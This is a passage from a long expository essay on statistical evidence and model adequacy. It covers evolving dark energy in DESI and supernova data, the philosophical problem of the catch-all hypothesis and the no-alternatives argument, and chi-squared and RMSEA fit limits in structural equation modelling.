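The largest gain in the table, 21.0, is out of date. It corresponds to 4.2 standard deviations, the unit physicists usually use for such results. A team led by Brodie Popovic has since recalibrated the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae and corrected the treatment of dust in their galaxies. According to Camilleri and colleagues, this reduced the preference for changing dark energy to about 3.2 standard deviations, although the result from the supernovae alone moved by less than 0.2. Small shifts matter to the combined result because the three kinds of data constrain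 different combinations of w₀ and wₐ.

When another team remeasured the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies, which are related to the supernovae's brightness, the result for Pantheon+ rose from 2.8 to 3.2 standard deviations and Union3's fell from 3.8 to 3.4. Unite, which combines Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's sample for a total of 2,884 supernovae, gives 3.1. Its companion paper on host galaxies, also called *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that the three collections now agree, each showing a preference of about three standard deviations when combined with the other data.

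The galaxy measurements have been steadier. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regrouped DESI's galaxies in two new ways and got 3.3 and 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the original grouping. *Dark Energy Survey* (2026) added that survey's own galaxy distances to an existing combination of data, which raised the gain only from 19.7 to 20.0.

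When Ong and colleagues repeated their calculation with the recalibrated supernovae, the Bayes factor fell from 28 to 0.74. They conclude that the earlier preference came from the calibration rather than a physical signal. The calibration explains the change in the Bayes factor well but not the whole misfit, because DESI and the CMB give a gain of 12.5 without any supernovae.

### Clearing a model is easier than condemning it

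We learn little from an upper bound on the Bayes factor unless it is low enough to rule out a high value. For the DESI and CMB data, the bound is 518, but the Bayes factor is 0.57, which slightly favours ΛCDM.

Noise alone can produce a high bound. If ΛCDM is true and the data measure all ten values of w well, each value lowers chi-squared by one on average by fitting noise. The average total gain of 10 gives a bound of e⁵, or about 150, and March and colleagues class a Bayes factor of that size as strong evidence. With a prior doubt of 1%, p(X)B would exceed one in 51% of data sets, even though ΛCDM was true. March and colleagues avoided this problem only because their data measured so little of the stand-in's curve. If all ten values had been well measured, a gain of 2.15 or less would have occurred in about one in 200 data sets.

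Noise is a less likely explanation for the recent gains, which come from two parameters. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value of a gain is e^(−gain/2), which is exactly one divided by the upper bound. The Unite gain of 12.4 has a p-value of 1/493, or 0.002, if the errors are normal and correctly estimated.

A p-value is easy to mistake for odds. Efstathiou's *Baryon Acoustic Oscillations from a Different Angle* (2025) examines a case with a gain of 8.0 and a p-value of 0.018, which could be misread as odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of dark energy that changes over time. Efstathiou points out that in the same case w is −1.08 ± 0.10 at the time when the data measure it best, which agrees with ΛCDM. If those were the actual odds, that agreement would have to be a coincidence. The objection is a good one, because 55 to 1 is only the most that any prior could give.

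The actual Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. Ong and colleagues let w₀ range from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2, as DESI did, and most of that range fits the data very badly. Limiting w₀ to between −2 and 0, and wₐ to between −2 and 0.5, would multiply their Bayes factor of 0.74 by three or four, which would slightly favour dark energy that changes over time.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations*, used a different kind of prior, based on a broad family of theories of gravity. Their stand-in has 29 free values of w, but the prior makes neighbouring values similar, so the data determine only about three independent features of the curve. The Bayes factor in favour of changing dark energy reached about 180 with the original Dark Energy Survey supernovae, compared with about 4 with Pantheon+. These are the peaks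 over a range of prior strengths, so they somewhat overstate the support for the stand-in.

A less generous bound is available without choosing a particular prior. Ong and colleagues quote the formula

B ≤ −1 / (e p ln p)

where p is the p-value and e is 2.718. It holds for a broad class of alternatives, but not for one placed exactly on the best fit after the fact. For the Unite data it gives 29 instead of 493. A prior doubt of 1% then rises to at most 23%, and p(X)B is 0.29, so by March and colleagues' rule ΛCDM is not yet in serious doubt. It is much less secure than in 2010, when even the more generous bound was only 2.93.

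Cosmologists interpret the evidence differently. Gu and colleagues think it implausible that future surveys will rescue ΛCDM, whereas Ong and colleagues think claims that dark energy is changing are overstated. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either.

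Better measurements of nearby supernovae could help settle the matter. When Camilleri and colleagues removed the 687 nearest supernovae from Unite, ΛCDM's best fit to the rest shifted by about two standard deviations. No other cut they tried had a substantial effect. A new survey has already measured more than 400 nearby supernovae with the same telescope and filters that the Dark Energy Survey used for distant ones.

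## How much probability belongs to theories nobody has proposed?

In the cosmological calculations, the conclusion about ΛCDM depended heavily on the prior doubt, and the method provides no way to set its value. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for decades about the same problem, which is how much probability to give the "catch-all hypothesis" that none of the listed theories is true.

Including the catch-all, C, adds the term P(E | C) P(C) to the denominator of Bayes' theorem, where E is the evidence. Both factors are unknown. P(C) is the prior doubt. P(E | C), the catch-all's likelihood, is an average over all the theories U₁, U₂, … that nobody has listed:

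P(E | C) = Σ P(E | Uₖ) P(Uₖ | C)

Nobody knows which theories belong in this sum or how much weight each should have. The sum appears in the denominator of every listed theory's probability, so the absolute probabilities of the listed theories are undetermined too.

After the twenty tosses, the switching coin had a probability of 94.3% when the only other models considered were the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. Suppose these three models share 90% of the prior probability equally and the catch-all has the other 10%. If the catch-all makes the record as probable as a fair coin does, the switching coin's probability is 93.2%. If the catch-all consists entirely of the sure-thing hypothesis for this record, it is 0.008%. In both cases the switching coin remains 27 times as probable as the fair coin, because their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

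### Jaynes's reserve hypothesis

In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes handles the missing alternative by specifying one in advance. In his example, an inspector tests items from a large box in which either one-sixth or one-third are defective, with prior probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. Every item tested is defective. If these were the only two hypotheses, 50 defective items in a row would put the odds at about 100 trillion to 1 in favour of "one-third", although such a run would be almost impossible under either. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and 99% of its output is defective, and gives it a prior probability of one in a million.

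| Defective items in a row | One-sixth defective | One-third defective | 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 15 | 0.0002% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Each defective item doubles the odds of a one-third defect rate over a one-sixth rate, but it nearly triples the odds of a broken machine over a one-third rate. After eleven defective items, the broken machine becomes the most probable explanation. Jaynes compares this reserve hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which goes unused until something unexpected happens.

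This works only because Jaynes specified the likelihood. Suppose the third hypothesis had been "something is wrong with the machine", with the same prior. If the fault makes half of the items defective, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.1% after eleven defective items. If every defect rate is equally likely, it has a probability of 14%. Depending on the fault, its probability could be anywhere from zero to 66%, and that of "one-third" anywhere from 34% to 99.5%.

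A reserve hypothesis also gains probability only when the data are surprising in the way it describes. Jaynes calculates that the broken-machine hypothesis can't overtake the others in the long run unless more than about 79% of the items are defective. If 60 out of 100 are defective, the one-third hypothesis ends up with practically all the probability, although a machine with that defect rate would produce that many defective items only about four times in 100 million.

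Jaynes accepts this limitation. He thinks an automatic reasoner that became sceptical in ways its users didn't control would be dangerous, so he leaves it to them to supply a reserve hypothesis and its prior probability when they expect to need one. The one in a million was simply low enough not to disturb the original problem.

### Comparing only the named theories

The statistician George Barnard thought the catch-all was a reason not to assign probabilities to hypotheses at all. In a discussion with Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Likelihoods don't have to add up to one, so an analyst can compare them without a complete list. Savage replied that "something else" completes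 any list, but admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague.

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, used the catch-all to represent an open mind and suggested giving numerical priors only to the other hypotheses. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) traces this idea to a paper he published in 1970.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon concentrated on the catch-all's likelihood. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon argued that nobody could estimate it without predicting the future course of science. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, therefore recommended judging two theories, T₁ and T₂, only against each other:

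P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(E | T₁) P(T₁)] / [P(E | T₂) P(T₂)]

The catch-all doesn't appear in this formula, so two scientists can agree on the ratio even if they disagree about unknown theories. But a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is compatible with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, and also with 0.1% and 0.0001%. An engineer deciding how large a safety margin to leave for unknown causes of failure needs to know which pair is right. Salmon's method doesn't need a value for p(X), the probability of the unknown theory, because it doesn't address whether the best theory is any good.

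### Taking probability from the catch-all

The philosopher John Earman described one way to give a newly invented theory the probability it needs, which is to take it from the catch-all. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a doctor's list contains the known causes of a patient's symptoms and a catch-all for unknown diseases. When researchers discover a new disease, the catch-all splits into that disease and a smaller catch-all, and the known diseases keep their prior probabilities.

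Earman was not satisfied with taking each new theory's probability from the catch-all, because later theories would have to start with less and less. If the catch-all begins with 10% and every new theory gets half of what remains, the tenth starts with about one in 10,000, however promising it is. He also doubted that this procedure could describe scientific revolutions, which may change the range of theories scientists can formulate.

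Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified. In their main example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for Salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is not, so with equal priors the inspector should be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is unclean. She then thinks of another explanation, that her test strips were contaminated and would have given a positive result for anything.

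Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding this hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" provides one:

1. Before the tests, the catch-all has a prior probability τ, which remains a symbol, and an unspecified likelihood. The two kitchen hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ.
2. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she gives this hypothesis a prior retroactively and subtracts it from τ.
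3. She calculates the probability of the old results under the new hypothesis, which is one.
4. She updates all three hypotheses on the old results, keeping the ratio between the two original ones unchanged.

If the three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen with sound strips. The probability of the latter falls to 0.03%, assuming one of the three is true. Between such discoveries, the inspector can ignore the catch-all and use ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

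Equal priors are possible only if τ is at least one-third, because each kitchen hypothesis has a prior of (1 − τ)/2 and an equal prior for the contaminated strips has to come out of τ. If an inspector had given all unlisted explanations together only 5%, contaminated strips could get at most 5%, compared with 47.5% for each kind of kitchen. The odds would still favor the strips, but by at most 329 to 1. Going from two theories to ten with equal priors would require an original catch-all of at least 80%.

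Wenmackers and Romeijn say that Earman's worry doesn't arise for them because τ has no definite value, but they concede that it returns once τ is given one, so their reply postpones the problem. They acknowledge that their method guides belief only on the supposition that the truth is on the current list. The method is a rule for revising probabilities when the list grows, and p(X) stays unknown throughout.

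Under standard conditions, a Bayesian who starts with the true hypothesis on the list will eventually make predictions that agree with it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people can keep adding false hypotheses that fit the past data too well. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twenty times, and someone then proposes the sure-thing hypothesis, which gives that exact record a probability of 1. Even with a prior of 1%, it is favored over the fair-coin hypothesis by more than 10,000 to 1. It will soon make a wrong prediction, but by then someone can propose another sure-thing hypothesis for the longer record.

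The paper's remedy is to give each new hypothesis the same likelihood for past data as the analyst's own earlier predictions, so that old evidence counts neither for nor against it. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the food inspector's five positive tests would then no longer support the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated. She would have to test more dishes, which Wenmackers and Romeijn had designed their method to avoid, and each new positive result would multiply the odds of contaminated strips over an unclean kitchen by five.

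### Keeping the old ratios

Economists arrived at a similar rule by studying how people should bet when they become aware of new possibilities. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø called it "reverse Bayesianism" in 2013. If A and B were both possibilities before the discovery, then

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

This rule adds possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the existing ones, whereas ordinary updating removes possibilities and rescales the rest. Karni and Vierø derived it from assumptions about which of a person's preferences between bets should stay the same when the person discovers a new possibility. In a later version, the person expects surprises, and their bets reveal the probability they assign to an outcome they can't yet describe. That gives a number for p(X), but it measures the person's attitude and doesn't show whether the attitude is reasonable.

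The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't always require people to keep the old ratios. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who was supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house. They suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two are planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems much less likely relative to the two just being good friends, although the person had considered both possibilities from the start.

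The food inspector's case supports their criticism. Before she thought of contaminated strips, the odds of an unclean kitchen over a clean one were 3.2 million to 1. But if the strips were contaminated, the test results are not evidence about the kitchen. Provided contamination is equally likely in either kind of kitchen, the odds of an unclean kitchen should fall to about even. Wenmackers and Romeijn's ratio stays at 3.2 million to 1 only because both of the hypotheses it compares assume sound strips. Their rule works once the inspector has noticed this assumption in her original hypotheses, but it can't help her notice it.

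### Unconceived alternatives

None of these rules gives any reason to think that p(X) is large or small. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for a reason in the history of science. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories just as well as the ones they held. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because the same hereditary material shaped both. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, at least to fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly.

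This argument could in principle yield a number. If ten comparable past theories had all been overturned by alternatives nobody had thought of, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one an 11/12 (92%) probability of being overturned in the same way. Such an estimate also avoids the problem of the catch-all's likelihood, because the past theories had already passed the tests of their day. Their failure rate is therefore an estimate of p(X) after the evidence, not before it.

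The number depends on which theories count as comparable. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most scientific work is recent, and that the best theories of the last several decades have mostly survived. If only two of the ten theories had been overturned, Laplace's rule would give 25%. But recent theories have had less time to fail. Other critics reply that a large modern research community is less likely to miss an alternative than one person such as Darwin. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants have made science more conservative, so it may now explore fewer alternatives. Many philosophers reply that the successful parts of an overturned theory often survive in its successor.

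These replies weaken any particular estimate, but a very small one is still hard to defend. Given the history of physics, a prior probability of one in a million that a fundamental theory of the universe is wrong looks much too low.

### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes argue in the opposite direction, that if they have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, there probably aren't many, and the theory is more likely to be right. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out conditions under which this reasoning is valid. They were thinking mainly of string theory, which would unify gravity with the other forces but which nobody has been able to test.

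Let T be the statement that a theory H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have found no alternative that explains the same data and meets the same theoretical requirements. The number of such alternatives, Y, is unknown. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knew Y, F would reveal nothing more about T.
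2. The difficulty of finding alternatives is independent of how many there are.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes H more likely to be adequate.
5. The scientist is unsure of Y, and at least two of the values it might have differ in their effect on both T and F.

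It follows that F raises the probability of T. Write yᵢ for the prior probability of i alternatives, and tᵢ and fᵢ for the probabilities of T and F if there are i alternatives. For a fixed level of difficulty,

P(T and F) − P(T) P(F) = ½ Σ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all pairs i and k. Fewer alternatives can only raise t and f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption guarantees that some terms are positive. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* proves the result without the second assumption.

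Suppose there is a 20% chance that H has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has four. If exactly one of the theories is adequate and each is equally likely to be that one, the prior probability of H is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. Scientists then search, with a 50% chance of finding each alternative that exists. If all four exist, the scientists would miss them all only one time in sixteen, so finding none raises the probability of H to 84%. In this example, p(X), the probability that an undiscovered theory is the adequate one, falls from 64% to 16%.

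The result is much weaker if the problem may be too hard. Suppose there is an even chance that scientists can't find any alternative, however many exist. An unsuccessful search then raises the probability of H only from 36% to 46%, but raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 50% to 80%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A convincing no-alternatives argument therefore needs evidence that scientists would probably have found an alternative if there had been one.

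It can also be hard to establish that a theory has no known alternatives. Dardashti and Hartmann note in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that scientists may disagree about this. In lecture slides with the same title, Hartmann (2016) explains that string theorists and supporters of loop quantum gravity, another approach to the same problem, place different requirements on a theory.

The argument has a mixed record. Physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, in 1964 and confirmed it in 2012. Hartmann says there was little doubt about it in the meantime, because nobody had found an alternative. But Newton's law of gravitation also went without a serious competitor for about two centuries. No explanation of Mercury's orbit that kept Newton's law was right, however few there were, because the requirement to keep the law was mistaken. Dardashti and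 Hartmann call it "innocuous" to assume that at least one of the possible theories is adequate, but that assumption was false for Mercury.

The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen rejects the fourth assumption. In *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument* (2015), he asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has, since scientists don't pick theories like lottery tickets. His counterexample has ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply a background hypothesis. When one of those five is ruled out, he calculates that the other four become slightly less probable, despite having fewer rivals. But he counts the same fact twice. Ruling out one hypothesis lowers the probability of the background hypothesis from 50% to 44%, and he then treats this drop as a second piece of evidence. Ordinary updating raises the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses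 from 10% to 11.1%. The counterexample fails, but his question is still a good one, because the 36% in the previous example came from treating theories like lottery tickets.

Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the theorem guarantees only some increase in probability, which may be negligible. For example, if the chance that there are no alternatives is 1% instead of 20%, and scientists have only a 5% chance of finding each of the four alternatives, an unsuccessful search raises the probability of H from 20.8% to 21.0%. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that priors giving a significant increase are plausible in a successful field of research.

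So the argument can produce a number for p(X), but only from a prior distribution for the number of alternatives, which is the original problem in another form. Even a prior that strongly favours few alternatives can make their expected number infinite. This happens if the probability of k alternatives is 0.61/k², for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, although there is then a 61% chance of just one. With this prior, if scientists would fail to find any of k alternatives with probability 1/k, an unsuccessful search reduces the expected number to about 1.4. Dawid and colleagues prove that no evidence can turn a finite expected number into an infinite one. Someone who is certain from the start that there are infinitely many alternatives will learn nothing from the search.

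Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a research programme's track record. If similar theories from the same programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the new theory. Stanford's argument also extrapolates from history, but it counts overturned theories instead of successful predictions. Newton's law would support both arguments, since it correctly predicted the position of Neptune and was later overturned.

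The same mathematics can also work against a hypothesis. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that failing to find a good argument for a claim can be evidence that the claim is false. Nobody has a good argument for or against the existence of a better theory. A physicist might use the missing argument for one as evidence against the catch-all, but Eva and Hartmann warn against considering only one side of the evidence.

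Failure to find alternatives to a theory is evidence for it only if people have seriously looked for them. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critical appraisal of Dawid's proposals, argues that developing many rival theories is especially necessary when experiments are scarce. Physicists who stopped looking for alternatives because none had been found would undermine their own argument.

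## When is a false model good enough?

Researchers in psychology, medicine and most other fields that study people already know that their models are simplifications and that better ones exist. An analyst needs to find out whether a model's errors are small enough to tolerate, and a p-value is a poor guide to that.

In *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test*, Berkson (1938) pointed out that chi-squared tests on very large samples tend to give small p-values, because real measurements never follow a normal curve exactly. He concluded that if a statistician already knows the test would reject the model given a large enough sample, they learn nothing new about whether the model is true by testing it on a smaller one.

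The blog post *The simplest demo that big data breaks p-value stats* shows how a larger sample can make the same tiny departure from independence statistically significant. Its example is a table whose counts total 162. The rows and columns would be independent if one cell held 10 instead of 11. Chi-squared is 0.046 with four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is practically one. Multiplying every count by 1,000 leaves the proportions unchanged, but chi-squared rises to 46 and the p-value falls to about two in a billion.

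For a false model with K degrees of freedom, chi-squared averages roughly

E[χ²] ≈ K + n × D

where n is the number of observations and D is the misfit per observation. Chance contributes K however large the sample is, while the contribution of the misfit grows with n. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a serious misfit or from a trivial one in a great deal of data.

### The same misfit in 200 people and 2,000

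Berkson's problem arises routinely in structural equation modelling, which McDonald and Ho describe as a regular method in the behavioural and social sciences for representing how variables depend on one another. A typical model uses a few unobserved traits, or factors, to explain the correlations between questionnaire answers.

The model has to reproduce the variances and covariances of the answers, so the data points are these values rather than the people. Twelve questions have 78 variances and covariances. A model with two correlated factors has 25 parameters, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom whether 200 people answered or 20,000. For a given misfit, chi-squared per degree of freedom therefore rises as more people answer. In a physicist's curve fit, the ratio stays about the same because extra measurements also add degrees of freedom.

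Psychologists often measure misfit by the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, gives the formula

RMSEA = √[(χ² − K) / (K(n − 1))]

with a value of zero if chi-squared is below K. Subtracting K removes the average contribution of chance, and dividing by n − 1 removes the growth with sample size. Rearranging the formula gives the chi-squared to expect from a model with a fixed misfit ε:

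E[χ²] ≈ K[1 + (n − 1)ε²]

A model with 50 degrees of freedom and a misfit of 0.05, which many researchers consider a close fit, has an expected chi-squared of about 75 (1.5 per degree of freedom) with 200 people and 300 (6 per degree of freedom) with 2,000. If the model were exactly true, chi-squared would reach 75 in 1.3% of samples and 300 in about two samples out of 10³⁷. With about 3,500 people, even a misfit of 0.01 would raise the average chi-squared to 67.5, the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the model.

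Kenny considers the chi-squared test reasonable for samples of about 75 to 200, but finds that it almost always rejects the model in samples of 400 or more. Newsom (2023), in *Some Clarifications and Recommendations on Fit Indices*, says this problem starts at samples of a little over 200.

### Two, three or five

One response is to accept a model if the ratio of chi-squared to its degrees of freedom does not exceed some fixed limit. *spss amos 21*, the manual for a program that fits these models, quotes the sources of the usual limits. In 1977, Wheaton and colleagues suggested that a ratio of about five or less was "beginning to be reasonable". In 1981, Carmines and McIver preferred two or three, based on their own experience. Marsh and Hocevar reported in 1985 that recommendations ranged from two to five, and Byrne wrote in 1989 that any ratio above two clearly indicated an inadequate fit.

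None of these limits takes the sample size into account. The table shows how many people it takes for a model with an RMSEA of 0.05 to reach each limit on average:

| Highest acceptable ratio | Proposed by | People needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Byrne | 401 |
| 3 | Carmines and McIver (upper figure) | 801 |
| 5 | Wheaton and colleagues | 1,601 |

With 50 degrees of freedom, a researcher using any of the three rules would usually accept the model after surveying 300 people but reject it after surveying 2,000.

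In *Assessment of Fit in Overidentified Models with Latent Variables*, Wheaton (1987) returned to how sample size affects measures of fit. He recommended using several measures and comparing the parameter estimates of a borderline model with those of a model that clearly fits. The comparison is the better idea because it shows whether the misfit changes anything the researcher wants to know.

### Fixed limits for the RMSEA

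The RMSEA corrects for sample size, at least on average. As TIBCO's *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit* points out, a limit on the RMSEA implies a limit on the chi-squared ratio that rises with sample size. A popular RMSEA limit of 0.06, from Hu and Bentler's 1999 paper with more than 95,000 citations, allows a ratio of up to 1.7 with 200 people and 8.2 with 2,000.

But chance alone can produce a high RMSEA when a model has few degrees of freedom. Kenny gives the example of a chi-squared of 2.098 with one degree of freedom and 70 people. The p-value is 0.15, which is not significant, but the RMSEA is 0.126, and even lenient researchers call anything above 0.10 a poor fit. A true model's RMSEA would exceed 0.10 in about 19% of such samples, but in only about 0.2% if the model had 50 degrees of freedom and the sample size stayed the same.

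Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, tested these cutoffs on about six million simulated data sets. They generated questionnaire answers from models with one or two factors, then fitted either the correct model or a wrong one. Some wrong models merged two factors into one, and others left out cross-loadings, which are links between a question and a second factor.

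The chi-squared ratio and the RMSEA generally rose as the mistakes in the model became larger, but they also depended on the estimation method, the correlation between the factors and the strength of the links between factors and answers. In the wrong models, fit indices were often more closely related to these features than to the size of the mistake. Stronger links made the same mistake look worse, so a model may fail a fixed limit when the questionnaire is well made, even though it would pass with noisier questions.

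Groskurth and colleagues recommend tailoring the limit to each study, for example by simulating data from a correct model and finding the value that the fit index exceeds in 5% of samples. In one of their scenarios, with a single factor, six questions and 200 people, the limits are 1.918 for the chi-squared ratio and 0.068 for the RMSEA. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* also reports that limits set by simulation often differ from the conventional ones. Some applied researchers have followed this advice. For example, *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, a study of a wellness questionnaire for women, does not rely on the conventional limits alone.

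These tailored limits control false alarms, but they bring back Berkson's problem, because a limit that 5% of true models exceed is a test of whether the model is exactly true. With 50 degrees of freedom, the tailored RMSEA limit would be about 0.042 for 200 people and 0.013 for 2,000. A model with a misfit of 0.05 would fail almost every time in the larger sample.

Researchers can avoid this by testing for a tolerable misfit instead of a perfect fit. Kenny describes a test of close fit, in which the null hypothesis is that the RMSEA is 0.05. With 50 degrees of freedom, the test rejects the model if chi-squared is above about 100 with 200 people, or about 356 with 2,000. These figures assume that chi-squared follows its theoretical distribution, and Yuan (2005) warns in *Fit Indices Versus Test Statistics* that few test statistics do so in practice.

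Other researchers adjust the labels for sample size. In *Clarifying the Implicit Assumptions of Two-Wave Mediation Models via the Latent Change*, the adjusted limit for a "close" fit falls from 0.23 with 50 people to 0.10 with 500, so "close" no longer means one size of misfit. Even with a fixed limit of 0.05, a researcher can't tell from the number alone which conclusions the misfit would spoil.

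### Adequate for what?

The statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. He also advised scientists not to worry about mice when there are tigers about. In a comparison of the averages of two large groups, a slightly lopsided distribution is usually a minor problem, while dependence between the measurements can be a serious one.

In 1993, Tiao and Xu called for tools that assess "the usefulness of an assumed model for specific purposes", an appeal that Gelman and colleagues quote. In a blog post on posterior predictive checks, Gelman writes that each check evaluates a particular use of a model. He doesn't accept a model just because it passes a check, since it may still have other faults.

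The philosopher Wendy Parker developed the idea into a general account of model evaluation, with climate models as a leading example. For Parker, whether a model is adequate depends on the task, who uses the model, how they use it, and the circumstances. A climate model might be good enough to project average global temperature but not rainfall in one valley. An overall fit score can't show this difference because it is the same for every use.

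An analyst can test adequacy for a purpose in four steps:

1. Name the quantity that the model has to supply.
2. Decide how large an error in that quantity would be tolerable, before looking at the results.
3. Predict the quantity for data that played no part in the fit, under conditions like those of the intended use.
4. Accept the model for this use only if the whole plausible range for the error is tolerable.

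Suppose a model overestimates patients' blood pressure by 1 unit on average, individual errors have a standard deviation of 10, and a doctor can tolerate an average error of 3. With 25 new patients, the 95% interval for the average error would typically run from about −3 to 5. That extends past the doctor's limit, so the model isn't yet acceptable. With 400 patients the interval would run from about 0 to 2, and with 10,000 from about 0.8 to 1.2. The largest sample shows that the model is biased, but by an amount the doctor can tolerate. Under this rule, more data help an adequate model pass, whereas in Berkson's case they make it more likely to fail.

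Whether a false model is good enough can depend on what it is used to predict. Suppose someone uses the fair-coin model from the twenty-toss example to forecast the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. The model predicts an average of 50 heads and a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60. If each toss really has a 3/19 chance of differing from the one before, the true average is about 49, but the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads is only about 64%. The model is adequate for predicting the average but not the range.

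### A failed test and a usable score

The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a standard psychological questionnaire, includes five questions about negative feelings. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* fits them with a single factor. The model fails the chi-squared test of exact fit (chi-squared = 17.97, df = 5, p = 0.003), and its RMSEA of 0.074 is above Hu and Bentler's limit. But the paper accepts the model because both values are below its tailored limits of 28.03 for chi-squared and 0.097 for the RMSEA.

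Those limits are meant to separate correct models from incorrect ones, but a model can be useful without being correct. Suppose a psychologist wants to add the five answers into one score and needs to know how much that score varies between people. The paper also reports a standardized root mean square residual, which measures the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts, of only 0.021. Even if the model missed all ten correlations by that much in the same direction, its estimate of the variance of the total standardized score would be off by only about 3%, assuming that the correlations average 0.5. A psychologist who can tolerate an error of 5% can therefore use the model for this purpose, despite the p-value. This does not establish whether the questions measure self-esteem.

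### A good fit and a wrong answer

Kenny cautions that a model can fit well and still give nonsensical results, such as an effect with the wrong sign. Groskurth and colleagues' simulations include a clear case of good fit with a wrong estimate. In some of them, two factors had a true correlation of 0.30, and the fitted model left out the cross-loadings. When a third of the questions had cross-loadings, the median estimated correlation was 0.54, yet the fit indices tended to look better than when only 17% did.

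An extreme case shows why. Suppose that every question about the second trait also reflects the first trait, one-third as strongly. Together these questions measure a blend of the two traits, F₂ + F₁/3. A model without cross-loadings fits perfectly, because it can treat the blend as the second factor. If both traits have a variance of one, the correlation between the first trait and the blend is

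(0.30 + 1/3) / √(1 + 1/9 + 2 × 0.30/3) = 0.55

The model's true misfit on the RMSEA scale is zero, so no sample is large enough to reveal the mistake. The model is safe to use for reproducing the correlations between answers, but it will mislead a psychologist who wants to know how distinct the two traits are. That psychologist needs outside information, such as a question that reflects only the second trait.

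Kazlauskaite's models of an ice stream and other physical systems likewise combined acceptable residuals with seriously wrong answers.

### When the purpose changes

A model's users can't always foresee what they or others will need from it. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve came within 4% of each of the thirteen counts. Its forecast for 1950 was 149 million people, less than 2% below the census count. But the curve levels off at 197 million, and it gives 190 million for 2020, when the census counted 331 million. The curve was accurate enough for planning a generation ahead but not a century ahead, and someone who saw its good record up to 1950 could easily have used it for both.

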